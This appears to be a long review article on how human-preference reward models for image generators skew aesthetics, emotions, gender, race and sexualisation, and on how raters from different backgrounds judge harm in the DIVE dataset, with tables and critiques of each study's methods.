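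Guo and colleagues say that reward models perform very poorly on this test. This is true of HPSv3 but not of PickScore, which matched GPT-5 at 85.3 per cent. HPSv3 may do worst because Ma and colleagues selected annotators and image pairs strictly, which left little room for someone who likes grainy, badly lit photographs. About 89 per cent of the annotators were also between 18 and 40.

Guo and colleagues tested emotions more cleanly. They generated happy images with Google's Nano Banana and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, aiming to change nothing else. When the prompt described the negative emotion, BLIP scored the edited image above the happy original 96 per cent of the time for anger, 79 per cent for fear and 95 per cent for sadness. For HPSv3, the figures were 19, 32 and 44 per cent, so it usually scored the happy image higher even when the prompt described a negative emotion.

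They next tested whether generators show the same tendency. Each generator made pictures from 30 neutral descriptions with one of four emotions inserted, and BLIP scored how clearly the face showed the requested emotion.

| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| PrefFlux | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
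| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev after training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. It became better at happy faces and much worse at faces showing the three negative emotions. PrefFlux, which was trained from the same generator to follow complicated prompts, shows no such loss. Each figure is an average over only 30 prompts, but DanceFlux got worse at all three emotions, and HPSv2.1 had penalised them in the previous test, though less than HPSv3 did.

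The results for ugly pictures are similar but less uniform. About 64 per cent of the time, DanceFlux's picture for the rewritten caption showed the requested ugliness no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore also made prettier pictures than its base model when the caption asked for ugly ones. But the training did not significantly reduce how often its pictures became uglier on request, so this generator still followed the request, though less fully.

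Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 photographs by people who had apparently used blur, grain or harsh exposure on purpose. They wrote captions that described these effects, then used a generator to make a clean version of each photograph from a caption that left the effects out. When HPSv3 scored both images against the full caption, the clean version scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitate damaged film and similar flaws, the gap was 13.2 points.

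The comparison with paintings is weaker. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. But the generators' pictures were made for different prompts, and a model trained to compare pictures for the same prompt gives little reason to trust score differences across prompts. The comparison with photographs avoids this problem because each pair shares a caption.

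### The taste in the training data

Guo and colleagues say that demographic bias mainly comes from a generator's original training data and aesthetic bias from human feedback. The LAION predictor complicates this distinction, because it filtered images by taste before Stable Diffusion's base model existed. Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections to see which pictures it scores highly.

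The first set contains the roughly 1.2 billion web images that scored at least 4.5. Taylor and colleagues looked at the captions of those that reached 6.5, a threshold researchers often use to choose images for fine-tuning. Captions that mention women appeared among these top images more often than chance would predict, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people less often. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" or "gays" in 102 and "transgender" in 9. These are counts of captions rather than of people pictured, and a caption is less likely to mention a trait its writer takes for granted, a point Taylor and colleagues make about white people.

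The second collection was 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached a score of 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze" that ranks art by white, Western taste. The museum's figures only partly support this interpretation. Just one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, so the predictor may mostly be giving low scores to photographs of objects. Still, 21 per cent of European paintings reached a score of 6, compared with 4 per cent of the Asian collection.

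The third collection, about 81,000 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, gives a fairer comparison of styles because it consists largely of paintings. Nearly half of the cityscapes scored 6 or higher, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762.

The raters may explain part of this skew. About 60 per cent of the predictor's training images were contest photographs, so the training set had far more realistic pictures than abstract ones. The researchers who first collected the contest votes also found that contests on themes such as fear received lower scores, and that voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures. A predictor trained on average scores could learn to give bleak pictures low scores and experimental ones middling scores. But the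 skew could also come from CLIP, which the predictor builds on, or from the predictor's design, which Schuhmann chose by eye. Taylor and colleagues had no version trained on other people's ratings for comparison, so they can't say how much of the skew came from the voters.

### "Users can ask for something else"

A developer could reply that most people like the favoured look, and that anyone who doesn't can ask for a different one in the prompt. The first claim has good support. In blind comparisons, voters usually prefer generators that have had this training, and a user who types only "a baker" probably does want a pleasant, well-lit portrait. Without knowing who is asking, it is hard to choose a better default than the majority's taste.

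But most users' preferences across all prompts don't settle what a model should produce for a particular one. Someone who asks for a grieving face isn't helped by most users' preference for cheerful faces. Guo and colleagues answer the reply similarly, saying that developers shouldn't sacrifice minority tastes to please the majority. They also concede that low clarity, one of the qualities they requested, might count as a technical flaw, though photographers often use blur deliberately.

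The second half of the reply is a factual claim that holds for some generators but not others. DanceFlux users who asked for an angry or ugly picture often didn't get one, and under ReNO a request for an unattractive face produced an attractive one. But Nano Banana did well on negative emotions in the table above, and it changed its pictures more than any other generator tested when the caption asked for ugliness. GPT-Image-2 drew the unattractive face that Mannering and colleagues requested. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well. Both are closed products, so outsiders can't tell whether their developers trained less on general taste or found a better way to train on it.

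Flux Krea followed the requests for ugliness better than any other version of FLUX that Guo and colleagues tested. This may be because its developers trained it on their own team's preferences, partly to avoid the usual AI look. However, it also started from an earlier, less processed version of the generator, which may explain the result instead.

These results suggest that generators ignore prompts when they are trained too hard on certain scores, and that this is avoidable. If a generator still follows requests for other looks, the developer's reply is reasonable, at least for users who know what to ask for. The reply doesn't help users who never think to ask, and "reversed alignment" is mainly a worry about them. Guo and colleagues report no experiment on whether people's taste changes in this way.

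### Does taste matter more as defects disappear?

Visible faults used to decide many comparisons, but they are becoming rarer. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults correctly identified images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71 per cent of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate was 54 per cent, which is close to guessing.

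If fewer pictures contain obvious faults, taste should decide more of raters' choices, even if their taste stays the same. This is an inference, since these studies did not measure it, but the Bradley-Terry formula shows why it is plausible. Suppose a normal hand is worth 2.20 points more than a six-fingered one, and warm light is worth 0.20. If only one of two portraits has a normal hand, it wins 92 per cent of the time when it also has the warm light and 88 per cent when the other portrait does, a difference of less than 4 percentage points. If both have normal hands, the warm portrait wins 55 per cent of the time and the plain one 45 per cent, a difference of 10 points. The same taste has nearly three times the effect on the vote, so a reward model trained on newer pictures would learn relatively more about light and less about hands. A preference for attractive faces could gain influence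 in the same way.

A commercial test offers weak support. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports on a comparison by 13 production professionals for Everypixel, a company that itself offers image generation. Weak models were easy to rank by their broken anatomy and garbled text, but with the best ones "people stop agreeing on which image is better". We would expect agreement to fall if personal taste were replacing shared judgments about faults.

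Detection is an imperfect measure of defects, though. A picture can pass for a photograph and still show four apples when the prompt asked for five, and a rater comparing two pictures may notice faults that someone looking at one picture misses. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a Microsoft experiment with more than 12,500 people, participants were right 62 per cent of the time overall and did best on human portraits. If faults in faces remain easier to see than faults in landscapes, the shift towards taste may be slowest for faces, where attractiveness matters most. A direct test would show the same raters pairs of faces from old generators and pairs from new ones, and check whether attractiveness predicts their choices better for the new pairs.

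## Does feedback change who appears in the images, and are raters the cause?

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" leaves the doctor's race and gender open, so the generator has to fill them in. Mannering and colleagues noticed that rewarding attractive faces also made faces younger and more female. Other researchers have measured such changes directly. Some are very large, but they don't all go in the same direction, and raters are only one of several possible causes.

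### More bare skin, mostly on women

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested reward models on three fast generators with ReNO, which changes only an image's starting noise. In one experiment, their prompts combined two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". After 100 rounds of optimisation, they compared each picture with the original. A classifier flagged sexual content, and other software measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

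On average, PickScore raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women. The published examples include unprompted undressing and sexual poses. PickScore had the largest effect of the scorers tested, but ImageReward and the LAION predictor produced a similar gap between women and men on one generator, SD-Turbo.

The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's. But the skin measurement doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as sexual, and it gives nearly the same ratio, so the finding looks solid for ReNO. It may not hold for commercial generators.

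PickScore may stand out because of where its training data came from. Visitors to Pick-a-Pic wrote their own prompts, and some presumably wanted sexual images (an earlier audit found illegal material in the dataset). Someone who asks for a nude and clicks the barer picture has made a sensible choice for that prompt. But a reward model can learn from many such clicks to score bare skin higher, even in images of a woman eating a banana. On this account, the prompts contribute to the effect as much as the clicks do. Retraining PickScore without the sexual prompts would test the idea, but Abdel Magid and colleagues did not do this.

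### Doctors who turn White

Another experiment used prompts that named only an occupation. The researchers wanted to start with an image of, say, a Black woman doctor and see whether the image still showed one after ReNO raised the score. Generators rarely produce such an image from a neutral prompt, so the researchers made reference pictures for 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. They then adjusted the starting noise over 400 steps until the neutral prompt gave a similar picture.

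After optimisation with HPS v2, a classifier labelled as White 89.2 per cent of the images it had originally labelled non-White. The figure was 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP. For Black subjects, it was over 80 per cent with both HPS v2 and ImageReward. Images originally labelled White nearly always kept that label. Gender labels changed too, with more than 39 per cent of the women labelled as men after optimisation with ImageReward and more than 26 per cent with CLIP.

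The scores themselves must account for much of the drift, because the images mostly kept their non-White labels when the researchers used the same procedure to lower the score instead of raising it. With HPS v2 and ImageReward, more people who were not Black at the start also came out labelled Black. The researchers had to search for noise that produced these doctors because the generator's usual doctor looks different, so any large change to the noise might bring the usual doctor back. But that should happen whether the score is raised or lowered.

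### The same faces with different jobs

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing pictures without changing them. They used three collections of counterfactual images, which are sets that differ in one attribute, such as perceived race, and otherwise match. They paired the pictures with prompts naming occupations or traits, such as "trustworthy" and "dishonest", and fitted this equation for each prompt:

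score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

They first rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a scorer responded only to picture quality and the prompt's literal content, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would be close to zero.

Many scores differed by gender, especially for occupations. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 named jobs. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men hold in US employment statistics, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women hold. Men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, but the reverse did not happen. The gaps were smaller in a collection that shows people in uniform or at work, so gender seems to affect the score most when a portrait includes no other evidence of the job.

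HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult. This fits the drift towards White faces, since a White face raises the score regardless of how the person is described.

The matching is imperfect, because pictures in a set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* raises a more basic concern by arguing that scorers reward fidelity. If the software that made these sets draws some groups worse than others, those groups will score lower for that reason. Bad drawing could explain a fixed ranking by race, but it doesn't easily explain the results for jobs, because the same two faces can swap places when the prompt changes from "nurse" to "handyman", even though the quality of the drawings stays the same.

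### From ratings to finished videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender and ethnicity from rating datasets through reward models to trained generators. The generators make video, but the reward models are ones commonly used for images.

The researchers began with comparisons from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic that show people doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or driving. When raters chose between a man and a woman, they chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in HPD v2, and the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Both results are weak evidence, because if each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

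The ethnicity result is weaker still. White people account for 43.3 per cent of the preferences in HPD v2 and 40.1 per cent in Pick-a-Pic, which Cai and colleagues call a strong preference for White people. But they don't give the share of White people in all the images that raters saw. If that share were 60 per cent, a 43 per cent share of the preferences would mean that raters had chosen against White people.

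Next, the researchers used FLUX to generate 100 pictures per prompt of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing the 42 activities. They scored the pictures against prompts that left out gender, then trained copies of one video generator on three of the reward models. The table shows the average gap between scores for pictures of men and women, in standard deviations, and what the trained generators produced. The last two columns convert the paper's bias scores into percentages.

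| Reward model used in training | Men's score minus women's | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

HPSv2.0 is the clearest case. It started from CLIP, whose gap is −0.07, and scored men much higher after training on HPD v2. The generator trained on HPSv2.0 then showed even fewer women, and the share of its videos in which every frame had the same gender label rose from 88.5 to 98.3 per cent.

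HPSv2.1 and PickScore are harder to interpret. Both score women slightly higher, which Cai and colleagues trace to the preference data. But neither average differs significantly from CLIP's, so the preference for women may have existed before any rater was involved. The researchers did not train a generator on CLIP alone. If doing so had also lowered the share of men to 60 or 70 per cent, raters' choices would not be needed to explain the result.

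The paper's own figures suggest that HPSv2.1 made White people slightly more dominant in the videos, although the paper concludes the opposite. It reports how far each group's share departs from an equal share, supposedly one-seventh, so a group that never appears should score −0.143. Several published scores are lower, one of them −0.43. The scores make sense only if "equal share" means one divided by the number of groups that appeared at all, which varies between generators. Converting the scores on that basis gives the last column of the table, where White people's share rises from 89 to 93 per cent under HPSv2.1. None of the three reward models changed that share much.

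HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 also scored White people lower, relative to other groups, than CLIP did. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite for HPS v2. Their pictures included many plain portraits, which they paired with job titles and adjectives, while these pictures show whole scenes with people doing things. A scorer's ranking of ethnic groups apparently doesn't carry over from one kind of picture to another.

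### Judging bias and quality separately

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested scorers for demographic bias and the ability to spot faults. To test for bias, they edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion. Scoring counts as fair if the scores for two versions of a picture differ by less than a set threshold. In the fault test, the scorer has to rate the intact picture higher than a blurred or distorted one.

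CLIP scored 57.4 per cent of pairs fairly and identified the intact picture 68.4 per cent of the time, excluding near-ties. The figures were 31.0 and 89.6 per cent for PickScore, and 40.9 and 81.8 per cent for ImageReward. Training on preferences seems to make models better at judging image quality but less even in their treatment of people.

However, scorers that barely distinguish between pictures do well on the fairness measure. One that gave every picture the same score would get 100 per cent. BLIP-v2, which had no preference training, gets 68.7 per cent on fairness, but it recognises the intact picture only 7.5 per cent of the time when near-ties count as mistakes. PickScore's scores are further apart, so the differences between them cross the threshold more easily. HPSv2.1 gets 55.0 per cent on fairness, almost as much as CLIP, and recognises 93.5 per cent of intact pictures, so fairness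 and recognising intact pictures don't have to conflict.

The researchers also trained six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one on feedback from HPSv2.1 and five on feedback from AI judges, and had people rank the results. On bias, the HPSv2.1 version came second with an average rank of 2.21, behind the GPT-4o version at 2.10. People did not rank the original model alongside them, so we can't tell whether any of the six sets of feedback made it more or less biased.

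*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected votes through a public website. Visitors saw pictures of people in a given occupation, made by two generators from a prompt in English or German, and voted separately on bias, image quality and match to the prompt. The site collected 1,377 votes from 459 comparisons. In the table, a higher bias rating means voters found a generator less biased. The shares of White faces come from a classifier.

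| Generator | Bias rating | Quality rating | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1114 | 868 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1024 | 1042 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1010 | 971 | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 952 | 1176 | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 900 | 943 | 91% | 88% |

DALL-E 3 ranks best on bias but last on quality, while FLUX.1-dev ranks first on quality and fourth on bias. At these ratings, FLUX should win about 85 per cent of quality votes against DALL-E 3 and lose about 72 per cent of bias votes. Each pair of generators has fewer than 50 comparisons, so the middle rankings could easily change, but the gap between these two is wide. The site also defined bias relative to "existing societal expectations", so a voter could reasonably call an all-male group of builders unbiased.

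These votes suggest that people can notice a lack of diversity and still prefer the picture, and a single click would not record their objection.

### More female in one study, more male in another

Mannering and colleagues found that training for reward from HPSv2.1 and PickScore made faces more female, while Abdel Magid and colleagues found that training for reward from ImageReward and CLIP turned many women into men. Both findings can be right because the studies used different scorers.

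The face-editing tests by Mannering and colleagues show the same division, with lipstick having opposite effects on PickScore and CLIP. CLIP's score also rises as the software makes a face more male, with a correlation of 0.28. ImageReward's score falls when a necklace appears (−0.34) and rises with bushier eyebrows (0.32). Even two versions of one reward model can differ. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, HPSv2.0 strongly favours men and HPSv2.1 slightly favours women.

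The prompts probably add to the difference. Mannering and colleagues mostly asked for faces, where a more feminine look may count as more attractive. Abdel Magid and colleagues asked for pilots, politicians and software developers, and scorers tend to give men higher scores for jobs like these. They also generated their women from noise they had specially searched for, which may have been easier to disturb. So it makes little sense to ask whether human feedback in general makes pictures more feminine. And preference raters can't have caused 26 per cent of women to become men under CLIP, because CLIP wasn't trained on their ratings.

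### How far to trust the labels

All these percentages come from software that labels the people in generated images. Those people don't exist and can't say how they identify, so the labels can only record what their faces resemble.

Abdel Magid and colleagues took portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender, sorted them into eight groups, and averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of the portraits in each group. They then labelled every generated person with the group whose average was closest. The method has no "unclear" label, so someone halfway between two groups still gets a definite label, and a small change can flip it. Optimisation also changes lighting and style, which might shift a picture towards a different average even if the person looks much the same. When the researchers tried classifying by skin tone instead, lighting strongly affected the estimates.

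The measurement is also partly circular, because CLIP supplies the labels, is one of the scorers, and was the starting point for HPS v2 and PickScore. Raising these scores may change features that CLIP detects more than features that people would notice. The effect for HPS v2 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a panel of people who didn't know which pictures had been optimised could give a more trustworthy figure.

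Cai and colleagues labelled gender and ethnicity by a vote of three vision-language models, then checked the labels on 400 videos. The labels matched the majority of three human annotators 99.0 per cent of the time for gender and 83.3 per cent for ethnicity. The gender labels are accurate enough to trust a fall from 90 to 61 per cent in the share of men, but a rise from 89 to 93 per cent in the share of White people is too small to rely on given the errors in the ethnicity labels.

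The studies also use different racial categories. Abdel Magid and colleagues sort people into Asian, Black, Latino and White. The *BAFIS* classifier uses White, Black, Asian and Indian, so it has to put Latino people in one of those groups. Cai and colleagues use seven groups. The percentages of White faces therefore can't be compared across studies. All three studies label everyone as either male or female.

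### The candidates other than raters' choices

To isolate the effect of the images raters saw, a developer would give the same raters the same instructions with two sets of images, one balanced by race and gender and one not. None of these studies did so, but the *BAFIS* figures show how strong the effect could be. For English prompts, 87 per cent of FLUX's faces are White, compared with 43 per cent of DALL-E 3's. Suppose raters compare portraits from the two models and choose only by quality, and FLUX wins 85 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of the winning pictures will then show White people, compared with about half of the losing ones. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to score White faces higher even though no rater had considered race.

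To isolate the effect of prompts, researchers can change the wording and keep everything else the same. *BAFIS* did this for finished generators. When the prompts changed from English to German, the share of White faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68 to 97 per cent, with the same weights and history of feedback. DALL-E 3 hardly changed, perhaps because it rewrites every prompt and translates German ones into English. The rewriting may also contribute to its greater diversity, which would then owe more to product design than to ratings. For reward models, the equivalent experiment would collect raters' choices on prompts that specify race and gender and on prompts that don't, then train a separate model on each set.

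A developer can test whether a reward model's bias came from raters or from its starting model by scoring the same pictures before and after preference training, or by training different starting models on the same choices. Christian and colleagues trained different language models on the same choices and found that associations from the starting model survived. For images, the best evidence comes from scorers that have had no preference training. CLIP usually ranks pictures of Black people last. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether a picture shows what the prompt describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, ranks pictures of White people above those of Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones. Both scorers learned their associations without raters comparing generated pictures, so demographic bias in a scorer doesn't prove that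 raters were biased.

CLIP turned 36.2 per cent of non-White subjects White, and HPS v2, which was built on CLIP, turned 89.2 per cent. The 53-point difference can't simply be attributed to preference training, because ReNO also gave the two scores different weights, 0.01 for CLIP and 5.0 for HPS v2. The scores use very different scales, so HPS v2 didn't necessarily have 500 times as much influence on the images, but nothing guarantees that the two had equal influence. Even if they did, the difference would reflect the images and prompts in HPD v2 as well as the raters' choices.

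To test whether the optimiser or the generator it starts from causes a change in who appears, researchers can apply one score with different methods and strengths, and run the same method with a score that has nothing to do with people. In their tests of sexualisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues included a score based only on fine detail in the image, and PickScore had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the same AI judges' feedback with both DPO and DDPO. People gave the version trained on Claude 3 Opus's feedback an average rank of 3.00 with DPO and 5.17 with DDPO, but the method made little difference with GPT-4o's feedback. The choice of method can therefore greatly affect how people rank the results, though these rankings don't measure who appears in the images.

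Even without feedback training, two generators showed men in about 74 and 88 per cent of their videos, although Cai and colleagues found slightly more women than men doing the 42 activities in the video collection behind them. The researchers suspect that the imbalance came from the older image generators on which developers built these two. Raters could have had some influence on those older generators through filters like the LAION predictor. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor's stricter threshold of 6.5 kept relatively more images whose captions mention Christians or Hindus and removed relatively more whose captions mention Jews or Muslims.

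### An experiment that would separate raters from the rest

To isolate raters' choices, researchers would make pairs of pictures that balance race, gender and quality, including many matched pairs that differ only in the person shown. They would give two or more groups of raters the same pairs, prompts and instructions. Choices on the matched pairs would show directly whether raters favour some people over others.

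The next step is to train one reward model on each group's choices, using the same starting model and settings. Another reward model would be trained on the same pairs with winners picked at random, to show what the starting model does by itself. Finally, the researchers would train copies of one generator on each reward model, equally hard, and have people describe who appears in the images without knowing which copy made them. If the copies differ by rater group, the raters caused the difference. But a drift towards White faces in every copy, including the one trained on random winners, would not have started with the raters.

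Cai and colleagues ran an experiment close to the second half of this, but without raters. They built 2.94 million pairs of images, each pairing a man with a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one version of the dataset the man is always marked as preferred, and in the other the woman is. The images, prompts, starting model and training method were identical. The reward model from the first version scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the one from the second scored women 0.74 higher than men. The video generator showed men 90 per cent of the time before this training, 98 per cent after training on the first version and 65 per cent after training on the second.

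This shows that choices alone can change who appears. Other causes still matter a lot, since men appeared in nearly two-thirds of the videos even after training on choices that always favored women. Real raters are never that uniform, and we can't learn from this experiment which gender they favor or how strongly. None of these studies repeated it with people making the choices. Doing so might not take an impractical number of votes, because Ban and colleagues got most of their improvement from about 100,000.

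## Do raters from different backgrounds judge harm differently?

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and other Google researchers (2025) compared how different groups judged harm in the same 1,000 generated images. They gave 637 raters the same instructions and published the ratings as a dataset called DIVE. Black raters and women tended to see more harm than White raters and men, but people within each group also disagreed a great deal. The researchers did not train a generator on these ratings, so DIVE can't show how much of the difference would carry over to a finished model.

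### Who rated, and which images

The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people for 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, five ethnicities and three age bands: Gen Z (18 to 27), millennials (28 to 43) and Gen X (44 and over). Each person saw about 50 images, each with its prompt, and scored every image twice from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Each image received about 32 ratings on average.

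Groups of equal size make comparisons easier, but the pool doesn't resemble any country's population, so its average rating doesn't represent the public's view. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. They had also agreed to see harmful content, so people who avoid it are missing. Some ethnic labels are also very broad. "East Asian" includes people registered as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians.

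The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, an open competition to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Five policy raters, trained to apply written safety rules, had already judged each entry. Rastogi and colleagues chose 450 images for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. Within each topic, they prioritized images on which the policy raters and the submitter had disagreed. The prompts include "beautiful secretary" and "people being taken by a tornado". Choosing disputed images gave the researchers more disagreement to study, but DIVE therefore can't show how often people disagree about ordinary pictures.

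### The size of the gaps

| Groups compared | Average harm to self | Chance that the first group's score is higher | Average harm to others | Chance that the first group's score is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 57% | 1.35 and 1.15 | 53% |
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 55% | 1.33 and 1.24 | 52% |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 0.97 and 0.96 | 50.3% | 1.28 and 1.27 | 50.2% |

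To calculate the percentages, the researchers compared scores from people who matched on the other two traits and had judged images on the same topic. If you took one score from a Black rater and one from a White rater, and always guessed that the higher score came from the Black rater, you would be right about 57 times in 100, counting each tie as half a correct guess. If the groups did not differ, you would be right 50 times. The figure is 55 for women and men, and close to 50 for the oldest and youngest raters.

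Gaps of this size can still change the verdict on borderline images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-rater panels, one drawn from a single group and the other from everyone else, and averaged each panel's scores. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two panels reached opposite verdicts at least half the time. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias images (about 5 to 6 per cent of them) that the other panel passed. White panels passed 17 that non-White panels flagged.

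People use rating scales differently, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that someone sees more harm. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) checked whether higher scores from each group went with a higher chance that policy raters had called the image unsafe. The link was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters. For example, when East Asian raters' most common score for an image rose from 1 to 3, that chance did not rise consistently. Yet both groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the others did. A developer who treats every 3 as equally serious will therefore misread some groups' ratings.

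Scale use probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Black and White raters. The gap in average scores is 0.43 for harm to self but 0.20 for harm to others, and it should be similar for both questions if Black raters simply preferred higher numbers. At least some of the gap therefore seems to reflect personal reactions to the images.

### Agreement within groups and between them

Overall inter-rater agreement in DIVE is 0.24. The researchers used a measure developed by Klaus Krippendorff, which corrects for chance:

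agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if someone had shuffled the ratings among the images. At 0.24, the raters disagreed about 76 per cent as much as shuffled ratings would.

Differences between groups account for little of this. Agreement is 0.26 among Black raters, 0.27 among White raters and 0.25 among women, so people who share one of these traits agree only slightly more than people in the pool as a whole. To measure how far a group has a view of its own, the researchers used the group association index (GAI):

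GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with outsiders as much as with one another. For Black raters it is 1.12, mostly because they agree less with outsiders than other groups do. When raters are grouped by both race and generation, the index is 1.38 for Gen Z Black raters (0.33 divided by 0.24) and 1.29 for Black millennials, but only 1.06 for Black Gen X raters. The two younger groups have a high index because their members agree more with one another. After the researchers corrected for the number of groups they tested, only Black raters as a whole and these two younger groups had an index significantly above 1.

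Some groups have an index below 1, meaning their members agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Gen X East Asian raters scored 0.83, which is less surprising given that the "East Asian" label also covers Middle Eastern people.

Even in the most cohesive group, agreement was only 0.33, so members still differed a lot. One young Black rater can't represent young Black people in general, and a developer who recruits one person from each group would learn very little about what the groups think.

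### Where policy raters differed

By majority vote, the policy raters called 24 per cent of DIVE's images unsafe. An earlier report on the same project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), found that 25 per cent of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse pool. Most of the disagreement was over bias. With violence, policy raters sometimes called images unsafe that the diverse pool considered safe.

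The researchers see this as evidence that policy raters have blind spots. They may be right, but their choice of images exaggerates the problem. They favoured entries that the submitter thought unsafe and most policy raters thought safe. As a result, all five policy raters had rated 366 of the 1,000 images safe. The original competition had 2,308 images that all five called unsafe, but DIVE includes only 55 of them. The dataset therefore over-represents possible mistakes by policy raters and includes few of their clear successes.

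The method of comparison also makes the diverse pool look stricter. The researchers took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, then used the most common result as the pool's score. A rater who saw no harm personally but thought others might be offended was therefore counted as seeing harm. A policy rater who passed an offensive picture may have noticed that it was offensive but found no rule against it. The researchers didn't collect the policy raters' demographic details, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of background.

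Mishra and colleagues compared each group's scores with those of the rest of the diverse pool and found that Black raters' scores matched worst. This was no longer so when they compared each group with policy raters instead. They suggest that the written rules may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that a general crowd overlooks, which complicates the idea that written rules mainly neglect minorities.

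### What raters counted as harm

DIVE's raters left 5,372 optional comments explaining their scores. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues found that many raters had judged things outside the safety categories. Some treated badly drawn faces as harmful or disturbing, and one took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Another described an image of red paint as "Scary without knowing it is paint." The instructions didn't mention image quality, so raters had to decide for themselves whether a drawing error was a harm.

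Raters also disagreed about what they were judging. The instructions told them to put the image first, but some scored the prompt as well. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. Others marked an image as harmful partly because it didn't match its prompt. When a picture contained both nudity and a stereotype, the nudity often seemed to outweigh the stereotype.

These comments can't show how common each kind of reasoning was, because they were mostly optional. A third of the raters wrote none, while 14 per cent wrote more than 20 each.

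Wang and colleagues also say that the guidelines shaped the moral reasons raters gave. The evidence for this is weak, because every rater saw the same guidelines and so there was no comparison. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for moral language and found it in 24.4 per cent of comments, 7.0 per cent of prompts and none of the instructions. If anything, this suggests that raters already had their moral reasons or found them in the pictures. The software also missed most of the moral appeals in a test on Reddit posts, where it found 42 per cent of those to care and 20 per cent of those to purity, a value related to disgust.

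The group differences are unlikely to arise mainly because people react more strongly to pictures of people like themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation using the gap between raters' harm scores for themselves and for others. The gap was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for non-White raters than for White raters. Both results stayed almost the same when the researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images from the first comparison and the 200 images about race and nationality from the second.

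### Different values, unclear questions and improvised answers

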